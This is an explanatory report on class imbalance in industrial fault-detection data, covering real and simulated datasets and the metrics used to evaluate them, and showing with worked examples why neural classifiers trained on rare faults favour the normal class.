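# Class imbalance in industrial fault detection: why neural classifiers favour the majority class, and how well the remedies work

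## What is class imbalance, and why do industrial monitoring data have it?

A dataset has class imbalance when one category of example greatly outnumbers another. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, learns from the examples in its training set, so an imbalanced set tends to produce one that favours the larger category. Industrial fault detection is a standard case. Operators of factories, power networks and railways fit their equipment with sensors, and engineers train neural networks on the recordings to tell normal running from a fault. Those recordings almost never contain equal amounts of normal and faulty running.

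### A pump and its classifier

A water pump might have a vibration sensor on its bearing housing. The sensor measures acceleration 12,000 times a second, and software cuts the signal into 0.1-second windows of 1,200 numbers each. A neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, turns each window into a number p between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the pump has a fault. When p exceeds the alarm threshold, often 0.5, the system raises an alarm.

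The network's weights start at random values. Training adjusts them using labelled windows, for which somebody has established whether the pump was faulty at the time. For each window the training program computes a cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) if the window is faulty and −ln(1 − p) if it is normal, where p is the network's output. A faulty window has a loss of 0.11 if the output is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The program averages the loss over all N windows and changes the weights in small steps to reduce that average. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, call the average the empirical risk. It substitutes for the expected loss over everything the machine might ever produce, which nobody can compute. In the unmodified average, every window has weight 1/N, whatever its class.

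Suppose the training set has 9,900 normal windows, the majority class, and 100 faulty ones, the minority class. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which is 99 here. The fault rate, the share of examples that are faulty, is 1%. With two classes and faults in the minority, the fault rate is 1/(1 + imbalance ratio).

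In this report, faults are always the positive class, just as a positive medical test points to disease. Much of the literature uses "positive" and "minority" interchangeably, but the positive class is not the minority when most of the data are faults, which happens more often than one might expect.

The ratio also doesn't show how many faulty examples there are. A set with 100 faulty windows in 10,000 has the same imbalance ratio as one with 10,000 in a million, but the second has 100 times as many faulty windows. Zhao and colleagues treat small samples and skewed proportions as separate difficulties that often occur together. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) compared fault detectors in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* and found that the number of faulty examples mattered more than the fault rate.

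### Why faults are usually rare

Industrial monitoring data are imbalanced mostly because machines spend much more time healthy than faulty. A pump that runs for two years and spends its last week with a damaged bearing yields about 1% faulty windows, all from one bearing. Designers of critical equipment try to make faults even rarer. Li (2017), in *Imbalanced Classification for Fault Detection in Monitored Critical Infrastructures*, gives this as the reason for the imbalance in such systems, and describes data from the brakes of a high-speed train with 308 failures and an imbalance ratio above 200. Preventive maintenance further reduces the number of recorded failures. If a crew replaces the pump's bearing every eighteen months, the breakdown is prevented and so never recorded.

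When a classifier inspects manufactured products, the imbalance also depends on where the inspection takes place. Wheat and colleagues point out that earlier quality checks remove defective items before the data are collected, so the end of the line, where quality should be highest, is one of the hardest places to collect defects. If 2% of new pumps leave assembly with a flaw and an earlier check catches nine in ten of those, about one in 500 pumps reaching the final test station is flawed.

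Labelling faults can also be difficult. Establishing that an item is faulty can take skilled staff or special equipment, and some tests destroy the item, so a manufacturer can run those tests on only a small number of products. Engineers can create faulty examples by damaging products on purpose, but Wheat and colleagues note that this wastes goods and that artificial damage may not resemble natural damage. The engineers also need to know which faults to create.

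Wheat and colleagues list ten open datasets from real production. They give fault rates for six, and the other four have no fault labels. The six appear below with those rates. The imbalance ratios are calculated from the same rates, except for the trucks and the hard drives, where better counts exist.

| Dataset | Use | Examples | Fault rate | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch Production Line | Product quality | 1,183,747 | 0.6% | about 170 |
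| Bosch CNC Machining | Product quality | 851 | 4% | 24 |
| Blade Wear Sample | Tool health | 6 | 50% | 1 |
| Plant Fault Detection (2015) | System monitoring | 672,530 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Scania air pressure system | Truck monitoring | 60,000 | 2% | 59 |
| Backblaze hard drives | Drive monitoring | 452,991,106 | 1% | 99 as listed, about 27,000 by daily record |

Several of these rates are misleading, the hard-drive figure most of all. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes a daily record for each of its drives, so the 453 million examples are drive-days. The 1% in the table, however, appears to be a yearly failure rate, which is the company's usual statistic. Klein (2021), in *Facts Figures and Insights from 250000 Hard Drives*, calculates this rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of drive-years, which is drive-days over 365. Backblaze's rate for 2025 was 1.36% by that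 method. A classifier that reads daily records faces a much more extreme imbalance. Tom's Hardware, in *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*, gives 4,317 failures in 115,638,676 drive-days, which is 0.004%, or roughly one failure for every 27,000 drive-days of normal operation.

The truck data have the opposite problem. Scania (2016) supplied 1,000 positive and 59,000 negative training examples, a fault rate of 1.7%. But the negative examples are trucks with failures in other components, with no healthy trucks included, and Scania's experts selected the data from a larger set. The 1.7% therefore does not estimate how often the air pressure system fails on the road. Similarly, the fault rate in Bosch's milling dataset is 4%, but the true rate in production is reportedly lower. A training set's fault rate depends partly on which examples people chose to keep,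 so the 30% in the 2015 plant data, which come from a competition, may not match the real rate either.

### When faults are the majority

Because real production data are scarce, much research uses simulators and test rigs, where faulty samples often outnumber normal ones. An experimenter studying faults needs many types, each at several sizes or loads, but has only one normal state to record. In a simulator, a fault is also no harder to produce than an hour of normal running.

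The best-known simulated example is the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper, and 52 process variables. The widely used version by Rieth, Amsel and colleagues, *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*, has 500 training runs for each of 20 fault types and 500 for the normal state, so 1 training run in 21 (4.8%) is normal. *Tennessee Eastman Process data set*, by Du, describes an older set of files in which one run in 22 is normal.

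Counting runs overstates the imbalance, however, because a faulty run begins normally. In the training files of Rieth and colleagues, each run has 500 samples, taken every three minutes, and the fault starts after an hour, so the first 20 samples of every faulty run are normal. The normal class therefore has 250,000 samples from the normal runs and 200,000 from the start of the faulty ones, which is 8.6% of the 5.25 million total. The test runs have 960 samples each and their faults start after eight hours, which raises the normal share to 20.6%. So the share of faulty samples drops from 91% in training to 79% in testing, although the process and the fault types are identical.

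A newer version by Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn (2021), *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, has 28 faults and runs of 100 hours. According to ICE's *Fault diagnosis*, the documentation of a software library that uses 2,800 of these runs, each fault starts at 30 hours, so 600 of the 2,000 samples in each run (30%) are normal. The full collection also has simulations of setpoint changes and of transitions between operating modes, and counting those as normal operation would change the share.

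Test rigs show the same pattern. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* offers vibration recordings from a two-horsepower motor, probably the most familiar data in bearing diagnosis. The experimenters cut faults of several diameters into the bearings by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks, and recorded most faults at four motor loads. The university's *Normal Baseline Data* lists four recordings of normal bearings, one per load. The fault tables contain 60 drive-end recordings at 12,000 readings a second, 52 more at 48,000 and 45 from the fan end. That makes 157 faulty recordings and 4 normal ones, so 2.5% of the recordings are normal. Few studies use all of these recordings. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023), for instance, uses the four normal recordings and the first 60 faulty ones, for an imbalance ratio of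 15.

| Dataset | What the count is of | Normal | Faulty | Normal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, 20 faults, training | Samples | 450,000 | 4,800,000 | 8.6% |
| Tennessee Eastman, 20 faults, test | Samples | 2,080,000 | 8,000,000 | 20.6% |
| Tennessee Eastman, extended, as in ICE | Samples | 1,680,000 | 3,920,000 | 30% |
| Case Western | Recordings | 4 | 157 | 2.5% |
| Paderborn | Bearing states | 6 | 26 | 19% |
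| Ottawa | Recordings | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The Paderborn counts are from Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download*. Vieira and colleagues describe the Ottawa data, which come from 20 bearings, each recorded once healthy, once with a weak fault and once with a strong one. They consider a surplus of faulty samples typical of fault diagnosis datasets, and the opposite of what a machine in service produces.

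The column showing what was counted matters because an analyst can change the ratio without collecting new data. *Deep Metric Learning Model for Imbalanced Fault Diagnosis* (2021) slides a window of 400 readings along the Case Western signals in steps of 32, so neighbouring windows share 92% of their content. A smaller step for the normal recordings would produce many more normal windows but add almost no information. Vieira and colleagues split the Case Western data evenly in a better way. In the faulty set-ups, one end of the motor still has a sound bearing, and they count the signal from that end as normal, which gives 72 normal and 72 faulty signals. However, the normal signals come from two physical bearings and the faulty ones from 18, so the imbalance ratio is 1 by signal but 9 by bearing.

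Simulated data can also reproduce the rarity of faults in real machines. The AI4I 2020 dataset, which contains 10,000 records from a simulated manufacturing process, has a failure rate of about 3.4% (Lazanas and Kampouropoulos, 2026, *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*).

### Detection and diagnosis

So far the pump's network has been used only for detection, a task with two classes, normal and faulty. Diagnosis means identifying which fault it is, so it has one class for the normal state and one for each fault type. Heo and Lee (2018), in *Fault detection and classification using artificial neural networks*, set up both tasks on the Tennessee Eastman data. For diagnosis, their network ends in a softmax layer, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest number.

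This rule compares each fault's probability with those of the other faults as well as with that of the normal state. Suppose the pump's diagnostic network assigns a probability of 0.40 to normal running, 0.25 to bearing damage, 0.20 to cavitation (vapour bubbles that collapse against the impeller) and 0.15 to a leaking seal. The predicted class is "normal", although the three faults together have a probability of 0.60. A two-class detector with the same information and a threshold of 0.5 would have raised the alarm.

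The choice of task can change which class is the minority. In the extended Tennessee Eastman data, detection has 70% faulty samples and 30% normal ones. Diagnosis splits the faulty samples among 28 types with 2.5% each, so the normal state becomes the largest class, twelve times the size of any other. In the training files of Rieth and colleagues, each fault type has 4.6% of the samples and the normal state has 8.6%. These data are therefore "imbalanced towards faults" only when the task is detection. A single imbalance ratio also describes a many-class problem poorly, as Zhao and colleagues note. Class sizes of 1,000, 10, 10 and 10 give the same ratio, 100, as class sizes of 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 10.

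Two-class detection avoids the competition among faults, but the common label still covers separate faults. In the *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020), a record counts as a machine failure if any one of several failure modes occurs, and the label does not identify which. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos stress that the modes have different physical causes. Heat dissipation failures, for example, occur when the process is barely warmer than the surrounding air and the machine turns slowly, while many other failures occur at high torque or heavy tool wear. The roughly 340 failures therefore form several small groups in different regions of the data.

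Vieira and colleagues prefer a third arrangement, in which the network gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each fault type and the pump counts as normal when every answer is no. The network can then report two faults at once, which softmax diagnosis allows only if the engineer adds a class for the combination. In the Ottawa data, 40 of the 60 recordings are faulty, but only 10 show an inner-race fault. A detector for that fault therefore has an imbalance ratio of 5, and the fault is again the minority class.

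## Why does high accuracy say so little when one class dominates?

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. On the pump data, a program that ignores the sensor and always outputs "normal" has an accuracy of 99%. This weakness on imbalanced data is well known, but accuracy remains the usual score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. They found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-class classifiers at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

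### How the majority class sets the score

Comparing a detector's alarms with the true labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are faulty windows with an alarm and false negatives (FN) are faulty windows without one. False positives (FP) are normal windows with an alarm and true negatives (TN) are normal windows without one. The detection rate is TP/(TP + FN), the share of faulty windows that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is FP/(FP + TN), the share of normal windows that it flags.

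Out of N windows, the number of faulty ones is N × fault rate, and the detector labels a share of them equal to its detection rate correctly. It also labels a share of the normal windows correctly, namely 1 − false alarm rate. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

accuracy = fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

Accuracy is the average of the scores on the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the windows. If 1% of windows are faulty, detecting all the faults instead of none raises accuracy by one percentage point, and a rise of about one point in the false alarm rate cancels that gain.

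A program that always outputs "normal" has an accuracy of 1 − fault rate. Subtracting this from a detector's accuracy leaves (TP − FP)/N, so the detector beats "always normal" only if more than half of its alarms are real. Many operators would accept a lower share, because checking a healthy pump costs much less than losing one. When faults are the majority, the comparison is with "always faulty", and the difference becomes (TN − FN)/N. The detector then has higher accuracy only if its correct "normal" outputs outnumber the faults it misses.

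The mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a method for creating artificial minority examples, show the same effect. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recount in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that a decision tree, which classifies by a series of simple tests, reached about 97% accuracy on these data, while always predicting the majority class gave 97.68%. By the formula above, the tree must have raised more false alarms than true ones. It could still have been more useful, since always predicting the majority class finds no abnormal cases. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although their consequences differed.

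### Rare faults: a worked example

The pump's training set had 9,900 normal windows and 100 faulty ones. Suppose an engineer tries two detectors on a test set with the same numbers. The cautious detector finds 30 of the faults and raises 10 false alarms. The sensitive detector finds 90 and raises 300.

| Detector | Faults found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
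| Always normal | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 50.0% |
| Cautious | 30 | 10 | 99.2% | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| Sensitive | 90 | 300 | 96.9% | 23.1% | 93.5% |

By accuracy, the sensitive detector is the worst of the three, although it finds three times as many faults as the cautious one.

Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real faults. It answers the question a maintenance crew would ask when an alarm goes off, but it takes no account of missed faults, so a detector that raises a single correct alarm and misses the other 99 faults has a precision of 100%. It also depends on the fault rate:

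precision = fault rate × detection rate / (fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate).

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate this with a classifier applied to two sets of 20 samples. In both, it finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its accuracy is still 0.6 but its precision drops to 0.33.

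Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and 1 − false alarm rate, which is what accuracy would be if half of all cases were faults. Both trivial programs, "always normal" and "always faulty", score 50%. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on the real fault rate. On the Backblaze hard drives, which had about one failure for every 27,000 normal drive-days, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate would have a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, but only about one alarm in 900 would be real.

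### Common faults: a worked example

Suppose the test data have 20 faulty examples for each normal one, as the Tennessee Eastman simulations do if one counts runs. A classifier that always predicts "faulty" then has an accuracy of 20/21, or 95.2%, and a false alarm rate of 100%.

*Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants* (Ahang, Charter and colleagues, 2024) warns that accuracy can mislead on highly imbalanced data and recommends F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, instead. This advice is sound only where faults are rare. On the survey's main benchmark, the Tennessee Eastman process, a classifier that always predicts a fault has 20 true positives for each false positive and misses no faults. Its F1 is 40/41, about 0.976, which is higher than its accuracy of 20/21, about 0.952. F1 simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives, so correct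 predictions on healthy machines don't count towards the score.

In a plant where 1% of windows are faulty, the same program would have an accuracy of 1%, a precision of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02. Its false alarm rate would still be 100% and its balanced accuracy 50%.

A less extreme detector can also score misleadingly well. One that finds 98% of faults but flags half of all normal examples has an accuracy of 95.7% and an F1 of 0.978 on the 20-to-1 data. In the plant, its accuracy would be about 50%, and only one alarm in 50 would be real.

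Inspection images have the same problem. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the share of anomalies in several benchmarks. In MVTec, a popular set of photographs of manufactured items, 73% of the test images show a defect, so flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.84. If the task is instead to mark the defective pixels in those images, only 3.3% of the pixels are positive, and an F1 of 0.84 would be a strong result.

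Papers on this process also use the abbreviation FDR in two nearly opposite senses. Ahang and colleagues define it as the false discovery rate, which is 1 − precision and should be low. However, the values of 88% to 99% that they quote from studies of recurrent networks are evidently fault detection rates, which should be high. A high detection rate alone doesn't show skill either, because a classifier that labels every sample faulty scores 100%.

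### Measures that combine both kinds of error

Several other measures combine the four counts into one number. The table applies them to the two pump detectors. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives the detection rate more weight than precision. In the last row, a missed fault is assumed to cost as much as 20 false alarms.

| Measure | Formula | Cautious | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.43 | 0.37 |
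| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN) | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| G-mean | √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)) | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Expected cost | (20 × FN + FP) / N | 0.141 | 0.050 |

The cautious detector does better on F1 and Matthews correlation and worse on the other three measures (for expected cost, lower is better). An engineer who picks a measure without considering costs is therefore choosing between the detectors arbitrarily.

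The G-mean is zero if the detector gets either class entirely wrong, so neither trivial program can score well. But like balanced accuracy, it does not take the fault rate into account. In simulations by Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), reported in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, the G-mean stayed the same as the class proportions changed.

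The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the alarms and the true labels. It uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Hermary and colleagues rescale it so that 0.5 is chance, so values from different papers may not be comparable. The Matthews correlation has no simple interpretation, and for the trivial programs the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. It also changes with the fault rate. The sensitive detector scores 0.45 on the pump data, but with the same detection and false alarm rates it would score 0.87 on a test set that is half faulty.

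Expected cost multiplies each type of error by its price:

expected cost = (cost of a missed fault × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP) / N.

If a missed fault costs k times as much as a false alarm, the cautious detector's errors cost 70k + 10 and the sensitive detector's cost 10k + 300, in units of one false alarm. The sensitive detector is cheaper once k exceeds about 4.8. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy is the special case in which both errors cost the same, k = 1. Balanced accuracy also implies a cost ratio, which depends on the class sizes. On the pump data, one missed fault counts as much as 99 false alarms, because there are 99 normal windows for each faulty one. On the 20-to-1 data, one false alarm counts as much as 20 missed faults, a ratio hardly any plant would choose.

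One difficulty with the formula is that somebody has to supply the costs, which also determine the best alarm threshold. Another is that it counts costs for each window separately, but missing one 0.1-second window of a damaged bearing costs nothing if the next window sets off the alarm. Costs per fault or per week of running are more realistic.

### Scoring the probabilities

Unlike the measures so far, which all need a threshold, the Brier score uses the predicted probabilities directly. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted fault probability and y is 1 for a faulty window and 0 for a normal one, so lower is better. When faults are rare, a low score is easy to get. A program that outputs 0.01 for every pump window has a Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a program that outputs 0.5 on balanced data, although neither distinguishes faulty windows from normal ones.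 The usual correction divides the score by that of the constant prediction and subtracts the result from 1, so that 0 means no better than the constant prediction and 1 means perfect.

Flores and colleagues describe the Brier score as an average of the costs over all possible ratios between the cost of one type of error and the cost of the other. This is useful when nobody knows the ratio, but it includes ratios that no operator would consider, so they propose limiting the average to a plausible range.

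In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) checked whether each of 32 measures gives the correct probabilities the best expected score, and whether it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both checks.

They also showed that the first question matters in practice, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its probabilities were too low on average, and 23% more tumours were malignant than predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved the Brier score but worsened accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation at the recommended threshold of 10%. More women now exceeded the threshold, which raised both the detection rate and the number of false positives. Those three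 measures don't take into account that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated.

### The dispute over the two curves

If a detector outputs a probability, its detection rate and false alarm rate depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate ("recall"), and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. For this area, guessing gives the fault rate, which is 0.01 on the pump data. When faults dominate, even guessing gives a high area. Hermary and colleagues give the example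 of a benchmark with 90% anomalies, where random scores reach 0.90.

Researchers have long argued over whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall when positives are rare. A false alarm rate of 3% looks tiny on an ROC plot, and readers used to balanced data will assume that most alarms are real. The precision-recall plot shows directly that most are false. Their objection is mostly to how people read the ROC plot, but others have turned it into a general rule that the precision-recall area is the better measure for imbalanced data.

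McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that rule. They found it in 424 papers, 167 of which gave no source. Another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often miscited for it, by Davis and Goadrich, compares the curves but doesn't say that the area under one is preferable.

Their main argument is mathematical. If each faulty window's score is used in turn as the threshold, each threshold has a false alarm rate, and the ROC area is 1 minus the average of these rates. The precision-recall area is also 1 minus an average, but each false alarm rate is first divided by the share of all windows scoring above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by 1 minus the fault rate. That share is small when the threshold is high, so the precision-recall area gives more weight to errors near the top of the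 ranking.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten windows by predicted probability of a fault, and the two faulty windows come second and eighth. Moving either one up a place, past a normal window, raises the ROC area from 0.563 to 0.625. The precision-recall area, calculated as average precision, depends more on the top of the list. It rises from 0.375 to 0.625 if the higher faulty window moves up, but only to 0.393 if the lower one does. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which errors matter, regardless of the imbalance. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for uses where missing a case has serious consequences. The precision-recall area suits uses where false alarms have serious consequences and only the top of the list gets attention.

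They also warn that if positives are much rarer in one group than in another, improving the precision-recall area tends to mean improving the ranking within the group that has more of them. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for this area favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking of the 1% group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar rates and clearer where the rates differed more. A fleet of old pumps that fail often and new ones that seldom do might have the same problem, although nobody in this dispute tested machines.

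Richardson and colleagues reached a similar view in the same year. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. The ROC areas stayed constant, but the precision-recall areas changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, for example, precision was 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. Dividing the precision-recall area by the fault rate, or subtracting the fault rate from it, didn't fix this, so these areas can't be compared between datasets with different fault rates. They also answered Saito and Rehmsmeier's objection that two classifiers can have the same ROC area even if one is much better at the top of the ranking. The ROC area up to a false alarm rate of 10% separates such classifiers and still doesn't depend on the fault rate.

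*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published review by Van Calster's medical group, also recommends the area under the ROC curve, as the earlier version did. But it acknowledges that the area measures only how well a model ranks cases. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the area, but no patient would then reach the threshold for surgery.

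Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on the ROC area in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*. They compared 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three datasets with about 3% positives or fewer. ROC areas were high even for combinations that did poorly on other measures, and they recommend Matthews correlation and F2 as the main scores. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The datasets contain no cost information, so the study can't show which measure leads to the cheapest detector, and agreement between measures doesn't make them right. The paper also mistakenly claims that comparisons between pairs of normal examples can swamp the ROC area, which compares only faulty examples with normal ones. On the pump data above, Matthews correlation and F2 rank different detectors first.

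Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) give a more practical example in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*. Their model predicted which of 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19 would need dialysis, and 9.5% did. The ROC area was 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model found only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis, with a precision of 54%. The model ranked patients well, but the threshold was probably too high for the purpose. A reader who saw only the ROC area would badly misjudge how the model performs in use.

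The rule still appears in industrial work. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), which presents an industrial anomaly detection system, calls the area under the precision-recall curve particularly informative for imbalanced data.

Neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area is quite right for a monitored machine. The pump produces 864,000 windows a day. If it is healthy, the cautious detector would raise about 870 false alarms a day and the sensitive one about 26,000, unless the software combines several windows before raising an alarm. Missed faults are expensive, so following McDermott and colleagues' advice would mean using the ROC area, but most of that area covers false alarm rates that no crew could tolerate. The precision-recall area concentrates on the usable range, but its value holds only for the fault rate of the test set. Reporting the detection rate at a false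 alarm rate the plant can accept avoids both problems.

### Which measures to report

When faults are rare, results should begin with the four counts and the test set's fault rate, because readers can calculate every threshold-based measure from them. The detection rate and the number of false alarms per day or week show what the detector would be like to work with. Precision needs to be recalculated for the plant's own fault rate. The sensitive detector's 23% would fall to about 3% if only one window in 1,000 were faulty. If the costs are roughly known, expected cost over a plausible range is the best basis for choosing between detectors. If a crew can inspect only a fixed number of machines each week, the precision among that many top-ranked machines is more relevant. Either area can supplement these figures, with the fault rate printed beside the precision-recall area as its baseline.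 Accuracy is worth reporting only alongside the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts "normal".

When faults dominate the test data, the false alarm rate matters most, because accuracy, F1 and the precision-recall area can all be high even if the classifier cannot recognise normal operation. Balanced accuracy, the G-mean and the ROC area reveal that failure. Precision and expected cost should be calculated with a realistic fault rate rather than the test set's. Data leakage can inflate all of these measures.

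The report should also state the number of independent normal recordings. The Case Western bearing data have four, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a false alarm rate per recording as high as 53%.

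## Why does a neural network learn to favour the majority class?

A network trained on the pump's 9,900 normal windows and 100 faulty ones usually labels doubtful windows normal, for two reasons. First, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted fault probabilities take the fault rate into account, and with faults at 1% those probabilities seldom exceed 0.5. Second, the normal windows determine almost every change to the weights early in training, so for a while the network can be much worse at finding faults than its data would allow. More training can correct the second problem but not the first, because it does not change which predictions minimise the loss.

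### The fault rate as part of the prediction

Suppose many windows have the same reading x, and a fraction q of them are faulty. If the network outputs p for this reading, its average loss on these windows is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. With enough data and flexibility, the network therefore outputs the posterior probability, which is the probability of a fault given the reading.

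Bayes' rule shows what goes into that number. Write π for the fault rate. The probability of a fault given x is π × P(x | fault) / P(x), and the probability of normal running is (1 − π) × P(x | normal) / P(x). Dividing one by the other cancels P(x), and taking logarithms gives

ln(P(fault | x) / P(normal | x)) = ln(P(x | fault) / P(x | normal)) + ln(π / (1 − π)).

The left side is the log-odds of a fault, which is zero when the fault probability p is 0.5. The network's last layer computes this number, z, and then converts it to p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The middle term is the evidence in the reading, which depends on how much more often faulty pumps produce that reading than healthy ones do. The last term depends only on the fault rate. At a 1% fault rate it is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so p exceeds 0.5 only for readings more than 99 times as common in faulty pumps as in healthy ones.

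How many faults the network misses as a result depends on how much the classes overlap. Suppose its only input is a pump's vibration level, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The mean is 0 for healthy pumps and higher for faulty ones. The table shows the results for a network that has learned the exact posterior probability of a fault and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds 0.5.

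| Faulty mean | Fault rate | Level where p = 0.5 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 50% | 3.00 | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 1% | 3.77 | 98.7% | 0.01% |

When classes overlap and faults are rare, a perfectly trained network can miss nine faults in ten and still make the fewest errors possible. In 10,000 windows, an alarm level of 3.30 leads to about 90 missed faults and 5 false alarms, whereas a level of 1.00 leads to 16 missed faults and 1,571 false alarms. Favouring the majority class is therefore correct if missed faults and false alarms count equally. The network's output is still informative below the threshold. A vibration level of 2, typical of a faulty pump, gets a p of about 0.07, which is below the threshold but seven times the fault rate.

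When the classes are far apart, the −4.6 hardly matters, because the evidence term is usually much larger. For example, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 two-class datasets. One dataset, of computer-intrusion records, had an imbalance ratio of 110, the third highest in the study, but its classes were almost completely separate. The network learned both classes at the same speed and did well on both in the test data.

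### The first steps of training

The log-odds formula describes a fully trained network. Partway through training, the detection rate can be even lower, including for faults that are easy to recognise.

The reason is easiest to see in the output bias b, a single adjustable number that the last layer adds to z for every window. The derivative of one window's loss with respect to b is p − y, where y is 1 for a faulty window and 0 for a normal one. Its average over the training set is the mean output minus the fault rate.

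Suppose all outputs start at 0.5. The normal windows contribute 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 to the average and the faulty ones contribute 0.01 × (−0.5) = −0.005, so the gradient is 0.49 and the normal windows have 99 times the influence of the faulty ones. With a step size of 0.1, b moves from 0 to −0.049 and the outputs fall to 0.488. This small change puts every output below the threshold, so the detection rate is zero after one step. A real network starts with outputs scattered around 0.5 and needs more steps, but b moves in the same direction.

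If nothing else in the network changed, b would fall until the mean output equalled the fault rate, at b = −4.6 and p = 0.01. At that point, each faulty window contributes 99 times as much to the gradient as each normal window, but normal windows are 99 times as common, so the contributions cancel.

By then the loss has dropped by 92%, from 0.693 to 0.056, and the network has reached 99% accuracy without using the sensor. Meanwhile, its loss on the faulty windows has risen from 0.693 to 4.6. On balanced data, the network could not reduce its loss this way, because the best constant output is 0.5, where training began.

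Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that this phase is common. The optimal constant solution is the best output for a network that must give the same output for every input. For class labels, it is the list of class frequencies.

The training of linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, can be worked out exactly. The relation between inputs and labels splits into separate components, and the network learns the stronger ones sooner. A bias has the same effect as an extra input that always equals 1, so it strengthens the component that all examples share. Given certain symmetries in the data, this component is provably the strongest, so the network learns it first. Nonlinear convolutional networks, the usual type for images, went through the same phase when trained on handwritten digits and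 photographs, as did human volunteers who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets.

Removing the biases did not stop the convolutional networks from doing this, because ordinary images have enough in common for the shared part to act as a bias. The phase disappeared only when the researchers also placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes shared no pixels. Windows from one vibration sensor also share features, such as the rhythm of the shaft, so a monitoring network without biases would probably start the same way.

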